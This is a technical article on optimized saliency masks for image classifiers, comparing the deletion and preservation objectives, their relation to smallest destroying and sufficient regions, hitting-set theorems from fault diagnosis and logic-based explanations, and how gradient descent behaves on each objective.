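# Deletion and preservation objectives in optimized saliency masks

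## What is an optimized saliency mask, and what can it be asked to find?

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each category it can recognize, such as "robin" or "truck". Often these scores are softmax probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A saliency map is an overlay on the input image that marks the parts responsible for one of the scores. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that most of the many methods for making these maps don't define what makes a region important, and that their inventors validate the maps afterwards, for example by checking that they line up with the object in the picture.

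To make an optimized saliency mask, a researcher first defines what makes a region important, for example that the model's score drops sharply when the region is removed. The researcher then writes this definition as a loss function and uses gradient descent to find a region that fits it. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) formulated the search this way for image classifiers.

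One of their pictures, labeled "chocolate sauce", shows a jar full of sauce and a plate with a spoon on it. They optimized a mask to blur as little of the picture as possible while lowering the "chocolate sauce" probability as far as possible. The mask blurred the spoon, although most people would expect the jar to matter more. When they perturbed each object by hand, the spoon did affect the score more than the jar. They attribute this to ImageNet, the photo collection used to train the classifier, having more spoons than jars in its "chocolate sauce" images, which appeared to be true when they looked through some of them.

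### The mask and the replacement

The mask $m$ assigns each pixel $u$ a value $m(u)$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, a value of 0 replaces it, and values in between do some of each. In the simplest case the edited image is

$$[\Phi(x_0;m)](u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1-m(u))\,r(u),$$

where $x_0$ is the original image and $r$ is the replacement. Fong and Vedaldi consider an average colour for $r$, or random noise drawn separately for each pixel. Their third option, and their usual choice, is blur. There the mask value sets how strongly to blur at each pixel, up to a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 10.

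An ordinary classifier needs a complete image, so a removed region must be replaced with something, and the score "without" the region is always the score with that replacement. Every replacement has side effects. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of painting a region plain green, which the classifier may treat as grass, and this may raise the score for "giraffe". Blur is less likely to add such evidence, but it also removes less, because mountains and seashores remain fairly recognizable when blurred. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that blurring does not fully remove anything, since the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones.

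### The two loss functions

Write $f_c$ for the score of the class $c$ that needs explaining. The *deletion game* of Fong and Vedaldi looks for the smallest region whose removal makes that score drop:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda\,\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)).$$

The first term is the area penalty. In it, $\|1-m\|_1$ is the sum of $1-m(u)$ over the mask, which equals the number of removed pixels when the mask contains only zeros and ones. The second term is the class score of the edited image, so a lower score means a lower loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the removed area counts relative to the class score.

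In the published settings, $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and the mask is a 28 by 28 grid, enlarged to the size of the image. Removing one grid cell must therefore lower the probability by at least 0.0001 to avoid raising the loss, and removing all 784 cells adds a penalty of about 0.08. At the true minimum, the remaining score can exceed the score of a fully blurred image by at most 0.08, because otherwise blurring everything would give a lower loss. For a confident prediction this penalty is weak, and it mainly favors small regions among those that already sharply lower the score.

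The *preservation game* looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda\,\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)).$$

With both terms reversed, the area penalty applies to what the mask keeps, and the minus sign means that a higher score lowers the loss. Fong and Vedaldi describe deletion as removing enough evidence to stop the network from recognizing the object, and preservation as finding a minimal subset of the evidence that is enough for recognition.

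In practice, the objective also includes a smoothness penalty, $\lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta$, to discourage ragged masks, because a finely patterned mask can change the classifier's output without hiding anything a person would call evidence.

The weights are a drawback of this design. Fong and colleagues point out that score, area and smoothness are not in the same units, so two choices of $\lambda$ give two different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area in advance, find the highest-scoring mask of that area, repeat for several areas, and report the smallest area at which the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

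### Smallest sufficient and smallest destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal, who were working in parallel, described the two goals by their outcomes and left the procedure out of the definitions. These are worth having verbatim:

- The smallest sufficient region (SSR) is the "smallest region of the image that alone allows a confident classification".
- The smallest destroying region (SDR) is the "smallest region of the image that when removed, prevents a confident classification".

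The SSR and SDR are the ideal solutions to the preservation and deletion games, respectively. Their definitions don't include a $\lambda$, a blur kernel or an optimizer, so they are useful standards for judging actual masks, which are attempts to find one of them by gradient descent.

The preservation goal is older than either paper. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, wanted to know what a network trained on 205 kinds of scene was using to tell a bedroom from an art gallery. They cut each correctly classified image into segments, removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct score the least, and repeated this until the network got the image wrong. What remained they called the minimal image representation. In a second version they used object outlines drawn by human annotators as the segments, which let them count what survived:

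- In bedrooms the bed survived in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.
- In art galleries, paintings survived in 81%.
- In bookstores, the bookcase survived in 96%.

This is a greedy search: it commits to one segment at a time and never puts one back. If two segments matter only as a pair, or if either would do without the other, the order of removal can decide the result. Fong and Vedaldi present their own method as an improvement on exactly this point, since a mask optimized by gradient descent adjusts all regions jointly. (It has its own ways of getting stuck, of course.)

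### The same problems with a threshold

The ideals are easier to reason about without the mask. Suppose the image is divided into parts, which could be pixels, grid cells or segments, and let $N$ be the set of all parts. For any subset $S$, let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the parts in $S$ are visible and the replacement fills the rest. Then $v(N)$ is the score of the original image, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the score when the replacement fills the whole image.

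This way of looking at the problem comes from Covert and colleagues, who write $u$ where $v$ stands here. They show that 26 explanation methods, these among them, come down to three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarize the resulting function on subsets. The two games can share the first two choices and differ only in the summary. Given a threshold $t$ for what counts as a sustained score, they are:

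$$\text{SSR: the smallest } S \text{ with } v(S) \ge t$$

$$\text{SDR: the smallest } D \text{ with } v(N \setminus D) < t$$

Covert and colleagues give the first problem in this form and attribute it to the greedy method of Zhou and colleagues. They write the deletion game with a penalty instead, minimizing $v(N \setminus D) + \lambda|D|$. The threshold version has the same aim but replaces the penalty of $\lambda$ per deleted part with an upper limit on $v(N \setminus D)$.

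If deletion and preservation share a single threshold $t$, then whenever we split an image into two pieces, keep one and replace the other, either the kept piece is sufficient or the replaced piece is destroying. The published games use two different thresholds. Fong and Vedaldi want preservation to hold the score at or above its original value and deletion to push it far below that value, which leaves a wide range of scores in between where a split achieves neither. The sizes of published deletion and preservation masks may therefore reflect different thresholds as well as different goals.

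Making more of the image visible does not always raise $v$. When Fong and Vedaldi perturbed a box on the back bumper of a truck, the "truck" probability rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Fong and colleagues show a similar effect in a porcupine image. With about 15% of the image visible, the best mask scored higher than the whole image. Hiding a distracting region can raise the score, so a preservation mask may score well partly because of what it hides.

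Finding the exact smallest mask means checking every subset in the worst case, and a 28 by 28 grid has $2^{784}$ of them, or roughly $10^{236}$. Practical methods therefore let mask values vary continuously between 0 and 1, and use their sum in place of a count. Fong and colleagues argue that one of their masks is informative about a whole family of edits, because no smaller mask reaches the same score. That is true of the ideal solution, but their experiments ran gradient descent at six areas from 5% to 80% of the image, so they show only that the optimizer found no adequate mask at the next smaller area they tried.

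### Conventions and names

The meaning of a mask value often causes confusion, partly because the formulas in the original paper are inconsistent. Fong and Vedaldi's formulas for constant colour and noise keep a pixel where $m = 1$, and their area penalties follow the same convention. But the printed formula for blur multiplies the blur width by $m$, which would blur the pixels that the other two formulas keep. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter version of their framework, repeats the blur formula as printed. Fong and colleagues make the blur width proportional to $1-m$, which is consistent with the other formulas.

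When a mask value of 1 keeps the image and 0 replaces it, a deletion mask is zero over the region it identifies, so a direct plot shows a dark hole over the object. Fong and Vedaldi therefore plot 1 minus the mask when they compare it with other saliency maps. Fong and colleagues build the subtraction into the objective by scoring the image under $1-m$, so that $m$ itself marks the region to remove. From here on, 1 keeps and 0 replaces, whichever convention a source uses.

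The names vary as well:

| | Region that sustains the score alone | Region whose removal destroys the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | preservation game | deletion game |
| Dabkowski and Gal | smallest sufficient region | smallest destroying region |
| Covert and colleagues | high-value subset | low-value subset |

"Low-value" refers to the score after the subset is removed, though the subset itself may be very important to the classifier. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) adds a "generation game" and a "repression game", which start from a fully replaced image and put information back. The resulting pictures are equivalent to those of the preservation game and the deletion game respectively, so the new games have the same goals and differ only in their starting point.

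Deletion and preservation objectives are most easily confused with evaluation metrics that have similar names. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, lists three uses of "deletion and preservation games", only one of which concerns minimal regions at a target score. Another is the area under a curve that tracks the class score as pixels are removed in order of saliency, using a finished saliency map from any method. This area is the deletion score, and the insertion score is its counterpart for adding pixels. A mask optimized for deletion is not guaranteed a good deletion score, because the objective concerns one region while the score depends on the order of all the pixels.

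### Two seals

Dabkowski and Gal show both kinds of region for one photograph of two seals, each found with Fong and Vedaldi's optimizer. The sufficient region is very small and shows only part of one seal's face, including the whiskers. Dabkowski and Gal think even a human would find it difficult to recognize, yet the classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The destroying region is much larger, and deleting it removes the evidence for seals from the whole photograph.

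This is a single image, and the deletion mask is not always the larger one. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that deletion generally gave the sparser explanations in its experiments. For the seals, the deletion mask is probably larger because part of one animal is enough to sustain the score, and hiding only that animal would leave another seal for the classifier to recognize.

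## Why do the two objectives pick different regions when evidence is repeated or spread out?

Small artificial cases make the reasoning about the two seals exact. They also show that the two regions can differ even when no evidence is repeated, and that a difference in size doesn't mean the same thing as a difference in location.

### Scores of 0 or 1

We divide the image into parts as before and let $v(S)$ be 1 if the visible parts $S$ are enough for the class and 0 otherwise. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then gives the same regions, so the choice of threshold can't cause the differences in these cases.

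Suppose the image has two copies of the evidence, $a$ and $b$, and either one is enough. The SSR is then a single copy, $\{a\}$ or $\{b\}$, but the SDR is $\{a,b\}$ because removing one copy leaves the other. If the classifier instead needs both parts, such as two wheels for "bicycle", the SSR is $\{a,b\}$ and the SDR is $\{a\}$ or $\{b\}$, because removing either part destroys the score.

More generally, suppose any $k$ of $n$ parts are enough for the classifier. Preservation has to keep $k$ parts, while deletion has to remove $n-k+1$ so that at most $k-1$ remain. The two sizes always add up to $n+1$, so the smaller the sufficient region, the larger the destroying region. For $n=10$, the sufficient and destroying regions have 3 and 8 parts when any three are enough, and 8 and 3 when the classifier needs eight. With $k=3$ there are 120 equally good SSRs and 45 equally good SDRs, and a mask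 shows only one of them.

The two objectives can also pick different regions of the same size. Suppose the classifier needs either $a$ and $b$ together or $c$ and $d$ together, where $a$ and $b$ could be the head and body of one animal, and $c$ and $d$ those of another. The SSR is one complete pair, so preservation shows a whole animal. Deletion has to break both pairs, which it can do by removing one part from each, so it shows a piece of each animal.

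| Visible parts that are enough | SSR | SDR | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ | $\{a\}$ or $\{b\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ | 1 and 2 |
| $a$ and $b$ | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a\}$ or $\{b\}$ | 2 and 1 |
| any 3 of 10 | any 3 parts | any 8 parts | 3 and 8 |
| any 8 of 10 | any 8 parts | any 3 parts | 8 and 3 |
| $a$ and $b$, or $c$ and $d$ | $\{a,b\}$ or $\{c,d\}$ | one part from each pair | 2 and 2 |

### Ten parts that each add a little

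Real scores are graded, and the published objectives use two thresholds. Take ten equal parts, each of which adds 0.2 to the score until it reaches 1:

$$v(S) = \min(1,\; 0.2\,|S|).$$

No single part raises the score above 0.2, so the evidence is distributed. Keeping the score at 0.9 or above requires five parts, since four give only 0.8. Pushing it below 0.1 requires removing all ten, because one remaining part still gives 0.2. The SSR therefore contains five of the ten parts, while the SDR contains all of them.

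Part of this difference comes from the cap on the score and part from the gap between the two thresholds. Changing them one at a time separates the effects:

| Score | Sustained at | Destroyed below | SSR size | SDR size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per part, capped at 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 per part, capped at 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.2 per part, capped at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.1 per part, no cap needed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
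| 0.1 per part, no cap needed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |

With a shared threshold of 0.9, the SDR shrinks from ten parts to six. Without the cap, the SSR grows from five parts to nine. At a shared threshold of 0.5, the capped score behaves exactly like the "any 3 of 10" case.

The cap is plausible because a softmax probability also levels off near 1 when the classifier is confident. An image can therefore have a small preservation mask and a large deletion mask even if nothing in it is repeated. This happens when the full image has more evidence than the classifier needs for a high probability, or when the deletion target is much harder to reach than the preservation target.

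### When the parts only add up

Suppose each part $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the score depends only on the total weight of the visible parts:

$$v(S) = g\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function. Fix the size of the region at $k$ parts. Preservation looks for the $k$ parts with the largest total weight, which are simply the $k$ heaviest. Deletion looks for the $k$ parts whose removal leaves the smallest total. Since the total over the whole image is fixed, leaving the least means removing the most, and the answer is again the $k$ heaviest. This works for any increasing $g$, and even if some weights are negative.

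For example, if the parts have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the region is limited to two parts, both objectives choose the parts weighing 4 and 3. If their thresholds produce regions of different sizes, the larger can always contain the smaller, because both objectives rank the parts the same way.

The exception is ties, which occur when parts have equal weights or when $g$ is flat over some range. The $k$ heaviest parts are still optimal for both problems, but other regions may do equally well.

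Most of the cases above have this additive form. For "any $k$ of $n$", every part has a weight of 1 and $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the total reaches $k$. The cases with two copies follow the same rule with $n=2$, where $k=1$ if either copy is enough and $k=2$ if both are needed. In all of these cases, the SSR and SDR differ in size only because of where the jump is.

The two pairs can't be written this way. Suppose suitable weights existed, with a jump at $\theta$. Since $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ are both enough, each has a total of at least $\theta$, so the four weights sum to at least $2\theta$. But neither $\{a,c\}$ nor $\{b,d\}$ is enough, so each has a total below $\theta$ and the same four weights sum to less than $2\theta$, which is a contradiction.

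So if no region of a given size is best for both objectives, the parts must interact in a way that no increasing function of a sum can reproduce. A difference in size between the regions the objectives pick is much weaker evidence of interaction, because saturation or the thresholds alone can produce it. Agreement at one size doesn't rule out interaction. In the example with two pairs, keeping any three parts sustains the score and removing them destroys it, so the objectives agree at size three even though they disagree at size two.

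This comparison should be possible on real images, since the fixed-area method of Fong and colleagues has both a preservation and a deletion version. Given two masks of equal area, one could remove the preservation region, keep the deletion region, and see whether each does clearly worse in the other's role. A visible difference between the masks wouldn't be enough, because they could be ties or failures of the optimizer. I expect fewer ties with the score before the softmax, because it doesn't level off at 1. The softmax can also add interactions of its own, because the probability of one class depends on how the removal changes the scores of all the others.

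### Destroying regions meet every sufficient region

There is an exact relation between the two kinds of region, which holds with or without interactions. For this, call any region $S$ sufficient if $v(S) \ge t$, and any region $D$ destroying if $v(N \setminus D) < t$, whatever its size. The relation needs three conditions:

- Both definitions use the same replacement, and so the same $v$.
- Both use the same threshold $t$.
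- The score never rises when evidence is removed. In symbols, $v(S) \le v(S')$ whenever $S$ is contained in $S'$. This property is *monotonicity*.

Under these conditions, a region is destroying exactly when it shares at least one part with every sufficient region. Such a region is called a *hitting set* for the collection of sufficient regions.

A region $D$ is destroying exactly when it meets every sufficient region. Suppose first that $D$ misses some sufficient region $S$. Removing $D$ leaves all of $S$ visible, so by monotonicity $v(N \setminus D) \ge v(S) \ge t$, and $D$ is not destroying. Conversely, if $D$ is not destroying, then $v(N \setminus D) \ge t$, so $N \setminus D$ is a sufficient region that $D$ misses. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that a region is sufficient exactly when it meets every destroying region.

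The SDR is therefore the smallest region that overlaps every sufficient region, which gives its size in the earlier cases. To overlap both $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, a region needs one part from each. To overlap every group of $k$ parts out of $n$, it must leave fewer than $k$ parts untouched. If an image contains five sufficient regions that don't overlap one another, the SDR has at least five parts.

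It also follows that a sufficient region and a destroying region always overlap. This still holds when deletion uses a lower threshold than preservation, because a region that pushes the score below the lower threshold also pushes it below the higher one. So if a preservation mask and a deletion mask for the same image share no parts, and each reaches its target with the same replacement, the score can't be monotone on that image.

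The converse holds only if both objectives use the same threshold. Otherwise, removing at least one part from every group that preserves the score may not be enough for deletion. In the example with ten parts and a capped score, any six parts include at least one from every group of five that keeps the score at 0.9 or above. Removing those six still leaves a score of 0.8, far above the deletion target of 0.1.

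### The relation in logic and fault diagnosis

Reiter proved this result for faulty systems in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), before saliency masks existed. One example of such a system is a circuit that adds binary digits but gives the wrong outputs. A *conflict set* is a set of components that can't all be working, given the observed behaviour. A *diagnosis* is a set of components that can be assumed faulty, with all others working normally, without contradicting that behaviour. It must also be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller set inside it would do.

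Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. His five-gate circuit has three diagnoses: one of the two XOR gates is faulty, the other XOR gate and the OR gate are both faulty, or the other XOR gate and one particular AND gate are both faulty.

A conflict set is like a sufficient region, because it is enough to produce the contradiction, and a diagnosis is like a destroying region. Reiter notes that adding components to a conflict set always gives another conflict set. This holds in logic because an extra assumption never removes a contradiction, but with an image classifier, enlarging a sufficient region may not give another sufficient region.

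Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to explanations of machine learning models in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

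One example from Ignatiev and colleagues is a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. It predicts "skips" for any long item, and "reads" for a short item if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, they give "short, new thread" as the only abductive explanation. This appears to be a slip, because "short, known author" also guarantees "reads" under the rules they print.

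The hitting-set relation can show whether "short, new thread" is the only abductive explanation. If it were, changing the thread alone would change the prediction. It doesn't, because the author is still known. The contrastive explanations are "short" alone and "new thread, known author" together.

Both contrastive explanations in this example are minimal, since neither contains an unnecessary part, but only "short" is the smallest, so only "short" corresponds to the SDR. "Short" also belongs to both abductive explanations because, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out, the contrastive explanations of size one are exactly the features that occur in every abductive explanation. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which the classifier needs both features 2 and 3. Together they form the only abductive explanation, and each alone is a contrastive one.

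*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) draws the further consequence that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. For masks, suppose a minimal sufficient region includes part $i$. Without $i$ the region is no longer sufficient, so hiding $i$ along with everything outside the region destroys the score. That hidden area contains a minimal destroying region, which must include $i$ because it has to overlap the sufficient region and $i$ is the only place where it can.

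A complete list of minimal sufficient regions would cover the same parts of the image as a complete list of minimal destroying regions. The preservation and deletion masks can look very different because each shows only one region from its list.

### One replacement or every possible value

The theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues doesn't transfer directly to optimized masks, because their explanations are defined over every value the other features could take. Monotonicity is then automatic, because if a set of values guarantees the prediction whatever the rest of the input is, fixing more values can't break the guarantee.

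A mask tests one replacement, or a few. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, separate the possible standards:

- *Baseline* sufficiency fills the rest of the input with one fixed choice of values. A preservation mask with a constant colour has this form, and so does one with a fixed blurred copy of the image.
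- *Probabilistic* sufficiency draws the rest from a distribution, and the prediction has to survive with at least a given probability.
- *Robust* sufficiency requires the prediction to survive every assignment within some range.

Baseline sufficiency gives the weakest guarantee of the three, but checking it takes only one run of the classifier. Finding the smallest such region is still NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations, so no known efficient method works in every case. Checking whether even one region meets the robust standard is computationally hard for neural networks. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) similarly argues that abductive and contrastive explanations are unsuitable for image classifiers because computing them efficiently requires a monotonic or linear model.

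An experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues shows how much the set of allowed values matters. They trained a classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes made by a generative network. For a real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge of the picture was often enough to change the prediction. The fakes often had a few grey pixels at the edges, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had learned to rely on this. A deletion mask that uses blur would probably miss such a pixel, because blurring a black pixel among black neighbours never turns it grey.

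This also affects the sizes of the explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues computed all explanations of both kinds for tree ensembles on six tabular datasets, and the contrastive ones tended to be smaller. They averaged at most 3.6 features on any dataset, while abductive explanations averaged as many as 7.5. I wouldn't conclude from this that deletion masks on images should be smaller than preservation masks. A contrastive explanation only has to change the predicted class and can use any feature values to do so, while a deletion mask has to lower the score with the replacement it is given.

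### Does the score ever rise when evidence is removed?

Monotonicity is the condition most likely to fail on images. It fails, for example, for the truck whose score rose when Fong and Vedaldi perturbed its bumper. Without monotonicity, only half of the hitting-set relation holds. A region that overlaps every sufficient region still destroys the score when deleted, because the second step of the proof doesn't use monotonicity. But a region can also destroy the score without overlapping every sufficient region.

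In an example with three parts, $a$ is the evidence for the class, $b$ is a distraction that cancels it, and $c$ is context that makes the distraction harmless. The score is 1 when $a$ is visible and either $b$ is hidden or $c$ is visible, and 0 otherwise. The SSR is $\{a\}$. Removing $a$ reduces the score to 0, but so does removing $c$, because $b$ then cancels $a$. A deletion mask could therefore mark $c$ and a preservation mask $a$, with no overlap between them.

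A stricter definition of "destroying" restores the full relation by requiring that no subset of the remaining image sustain the score. This amounts to replacing $v(S)$ with the highest score of any subset of $S$, which can't fall as $S$ grows. The SSR stays the same. In the example, $\{c\}$ no longer counts as destroying, because $a$ alone would still sustain the score, and the SDR is $\{a\}$. This definition requires an extra search inside the remaining image for every candidate deletion.

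Averaging over many random replacements doesn't guarantee monotonicity. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for a single prediction, monotonicity holds when the prediction must stay the same under every replacement, but can fail when it only has to stay the same with a certain probability. They also show that a greedy search that removes one feature at a time can then stop too early, because it may be possible to remove a group of features together even when no single feature can be removed. This can't happen with a monotone score. The greedy segment removal of Zhou and colleagues can stop too early for the same reason.

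How often does monotonicity fail in practice? The closest published measurement is from Fong and colleagues, who expected that hiding evidence would only lower the classifier's confidence. They optimized preservation masks at several areas and checked whether the score increased with area:

$$a_1 \le a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(\Phi(x_0;m_{a_1})) \le f_c(\Phi(x_0;m_{a_2})),$$

where $m_a$ is the mask they found for area $a$, and $f_c$ here is the score before the softmax. They tested this for all areas below $a^*$, the smallest area at which the kept region scores at least as high as the whole image. It held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that the network mostly integrates evidence monotonically.

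The test supports the hitting-set relation less strongly than it appears to. Monotonicity concerns every region and every larger region that contains it, but the test compares only the best mask found at one area with the best mask found at another. Each mask comes from a separate optimization, so the larger one may not contain the smaller. The optimizer can also avoid anything harmful when it has more area to use.

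The example with the distraction would pass the test because its best possible score never falls as size increases. That score is 1 at every size from one part to three, reached by keeping $a$, then $a$ and $c$, then all three parts. Yet adding $b$ to $a$ lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Restricting the test to areas below $a^*$ removes another source of failures. In the porcupine image, a mask scored higher than the whole image, so the score must fall somewhere between that mask's area and the full picture. The test excludes those larger areas.

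The test may also involve few comparisons. If it used the same six areas as the paper's other masks (5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%), an image with $a^*$ at 20% would contribute only one, between 5% and 10%. An image with $a^*$ at 5% or 10% would contribute none and pass automatically.

The 1.55% of failures are also hard to interpret. A monotone score would always pass if the optimization were perfect, so a failure could mean that the extra area lowered the score, or only that the optimizer found a poor mask at the larger area. A more direct test would add random parts to random regions, using the same replacement as the masks, and count how often the score falls.

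## How does gradient-based optimization treat the two objectives differently?

The hitting-set relation applies to the best possible regions, but optimization produces the mask that gradient descent reaches from its starting point. When evidence is repeated, deletion and preservation can behave very differently from the same starting point.

### Two copies of the evidence

Suppose an image has two parts, and either one sustains the score. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be their mask values, and let the score be

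$$f = 1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2).$$

This is 1 if the mask fully keeps either part, and 0 if it replaces both. The area weight is 0.1 per part.

For deletion it is easier to work with the removed amounts, $d_1 = 1-m_1$ and $d_2 = 1-m_2$. The loss and its slope are

$$L_{\text{del}} = 0.1(d_1+d_2) + 1 - d_1d_2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{del}}}{\partial d_1} = 0.1 - d_2.$$

The intact image has a loss of 1, and removing both copies gives the minimum, 0.2. But at the intact image, removing a little of one copy doesn't affect the score because the other copy is still whole, so the only slope comes from the area penalty. That slope is $+0.1$ for both $d_1$ and $d_2$, so gradient descent would lower $d_1$ and $d_2$, but they are already zero and the mask doesn't change.

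If the search starts at $d_1=d_2=0.2$ instead, both slopes are $-0.1$. Descent then removes more of each copy, which makes the slopes steeper, until both copies are gone. The slopes add up to $0.2-(d_1+d_2)$, so with small steps the total amount removed shrinks if it starts below 0.2 and grows if it starts above.

For preservation, the loss and slope are

$$L_{\text{pres}} = 0.1(m_1+m_2) - 1 + (1-m_1)(1-m_2), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{pres}}}{\partial m_1} = 0.1 - (1-m_2).$$

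At the intact image the area penalty is again the only source of slope, but now it favors removal. Both mask values fall together until they reach 0.9, where the slopes are zero. This is a saddle point with a loss of $-0.81$, higher than the $-0.9$ from keeping a single copy. If $m_1$ is even slightly larger than $m_2$, the difference grows until the mask keeps the first copy and replaces the second. Since the copies are equally good, noise or rounding determines which one survives, and the result gives no information about the classifier.

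If the classifier needs both parts, so that $f=m_1m_2$, the same algebra applies with the objectives swapped:

| The classifier needs | Objective | Starting from the intact image | Starting from a fully replaced image |
|---|---|---|---|
| either part | deletion | stuck, removes nothing | removes both |
| either part | preservation | saddle, then keeps one | saddle, then keeps one |
| both parts | deletion | saddle, then removes one | saddle, then removes one |
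| both parts | preservation | keeps both | stuck, keeps nothing |

Gradient-based optimization reaches the best possible outcome in all but two cases. Deletion gets stuck on repeated evidence if it starts from the intact image, and preservation gets stuck on jointly needed evidence if it starts from a fully deleted one.

An area weight of 0.1 per part exaggerates the problem for published settings. Fong and Vedaldi use 0.0001 per grid cell, so removing a copy that covers 100 cells adds a penalty of 0.01, and descent escapes once the total amount removed exceeds 0.02. Descent that starts from the intact image, where nothing has been removed, still gets stuck. The problem also depends on the score being flat near the intact image. Before the softmax, two copies will often both add to the class score, so removing a little of either one lowers it immediately.

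### Starting masks

In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi tried starting with every mask value at 0, 0.5 or 1, and with random values. They got the best results by starting with a mask that already covered enough of the object to suppress the score.

Their starting mask is a disc at the centre of the image, whose radius they increase in steps of 5 pixels. For deletion, they take the smallest disc whose removal lowers the normalized score by at least 99%, where 0% means no change from the original and 100% means the score of a fully blurred image. For preservation, they take the smallest disc that keeps at least 99% of the score. They then blur the disc's edge so that it doesn't trigger an artifact.

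In the example with two copies, a deletion disc has to cover almost all of both copies to suppress the score by 99%. Descent therefore starts far beyond the point where it would return to the intact image, and mostly has to trim the unnecessary parts of the disc. A preservation disc needs to reach only one copy, usually the one closer to the centre, and nothing drives descent to switch to the other. If real images behave like the example, preservation masks from this procedure favor central copies, whatever the classifier relies on.

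In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) optimize the probability of keeping each pixel instead of how much to blur it. At each step, they draw several binary masks from these probabilities and score the resulting images. If the score is 1 whenever either copy is visible, and the copies are kept with probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, the average score over these masks is exactly $1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$. They start every probability at 0.5, which they found sped up convergence and avoided trivial solutions. In the example, this starting point is well outside the deletion trap.

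*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* introduces FGVis, a method that draws each initial mask value at random. The range is 0.99 to 1 for deletion and preservation, and 0 to 0.01 for the versions that start from an empty image. This initialization is meant to avoid instabilities. In the example, the noise would also determine which of two equal copies a preservation mask keeps.

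### Looking further than the local slope

Another solution is to keep the intact image as the starting point and change the direction of descent. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, do this with a deletion method called I-GOS. It averages the gradient of the score over a series of masks between a fully replaced image and the current mask $m$:

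$$\nabla^{IG} f(m) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f\big(\Phi(x_0;\tfrac{s}{S}m)\big)}{\partial m}.$$

$S$ is usually 20. The area and smoothness penalties keep their ordinary gradients. The search can head towards a fully replaced image because that image is already known to have a low score, and the penalties limit how much the search removes.

For two copies, the ordinary slope of the score is zero at the intact image, but the term at $t=s/S$ equals $t(1-t)$. These terms average about $1/6$, which exceeds the area weight of 0.1, so the mask starts removing both copies. The average only increases as the copies disappear, so the mask keeps removing them until both are gone. With an area weight above $1/6$, I-GOS would get stuck as well.

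Step size also matters. Removing a little of both copies raises the loss, which falls below its starting value only once more than 0.2 of each copy is gone. I-GOS starts with a large step and shrinks it until the loss falls enough, and Qi and colleagues note that this works only if the first step is large.

On VGG19, an image classifier, they compared I-GOS with Fong and Vedaldi's method using 28 by 28 masks and three pairs of penalty weights. I-GOS reached a lower loss each time. The average was 0.22 against 0.33 with the smallest weights and 0.61 against 0.68 with the largest. Both methods were minimizing the same loss, so the older one was often stopping short of the best deletion mask. This doesn't show that repeated evidence was the cause, because I-GOS also has its own step-size rule and adds noise to the image. Qi and colleagues report that it still stops at a local optimum in some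 cases. (Its successor, iGOS++, uses a combined objective.)

### Mostly replaced and mostly intact images

When the regions are small, the two objectives give the classifier very different inputs. A preservation mask that keeps 10% of the image replaces the other 90%, while a deletion mask replaces only the 10% it removes. A poor replacement is therefore a bigger problem for preservation, because it fills most of the input.

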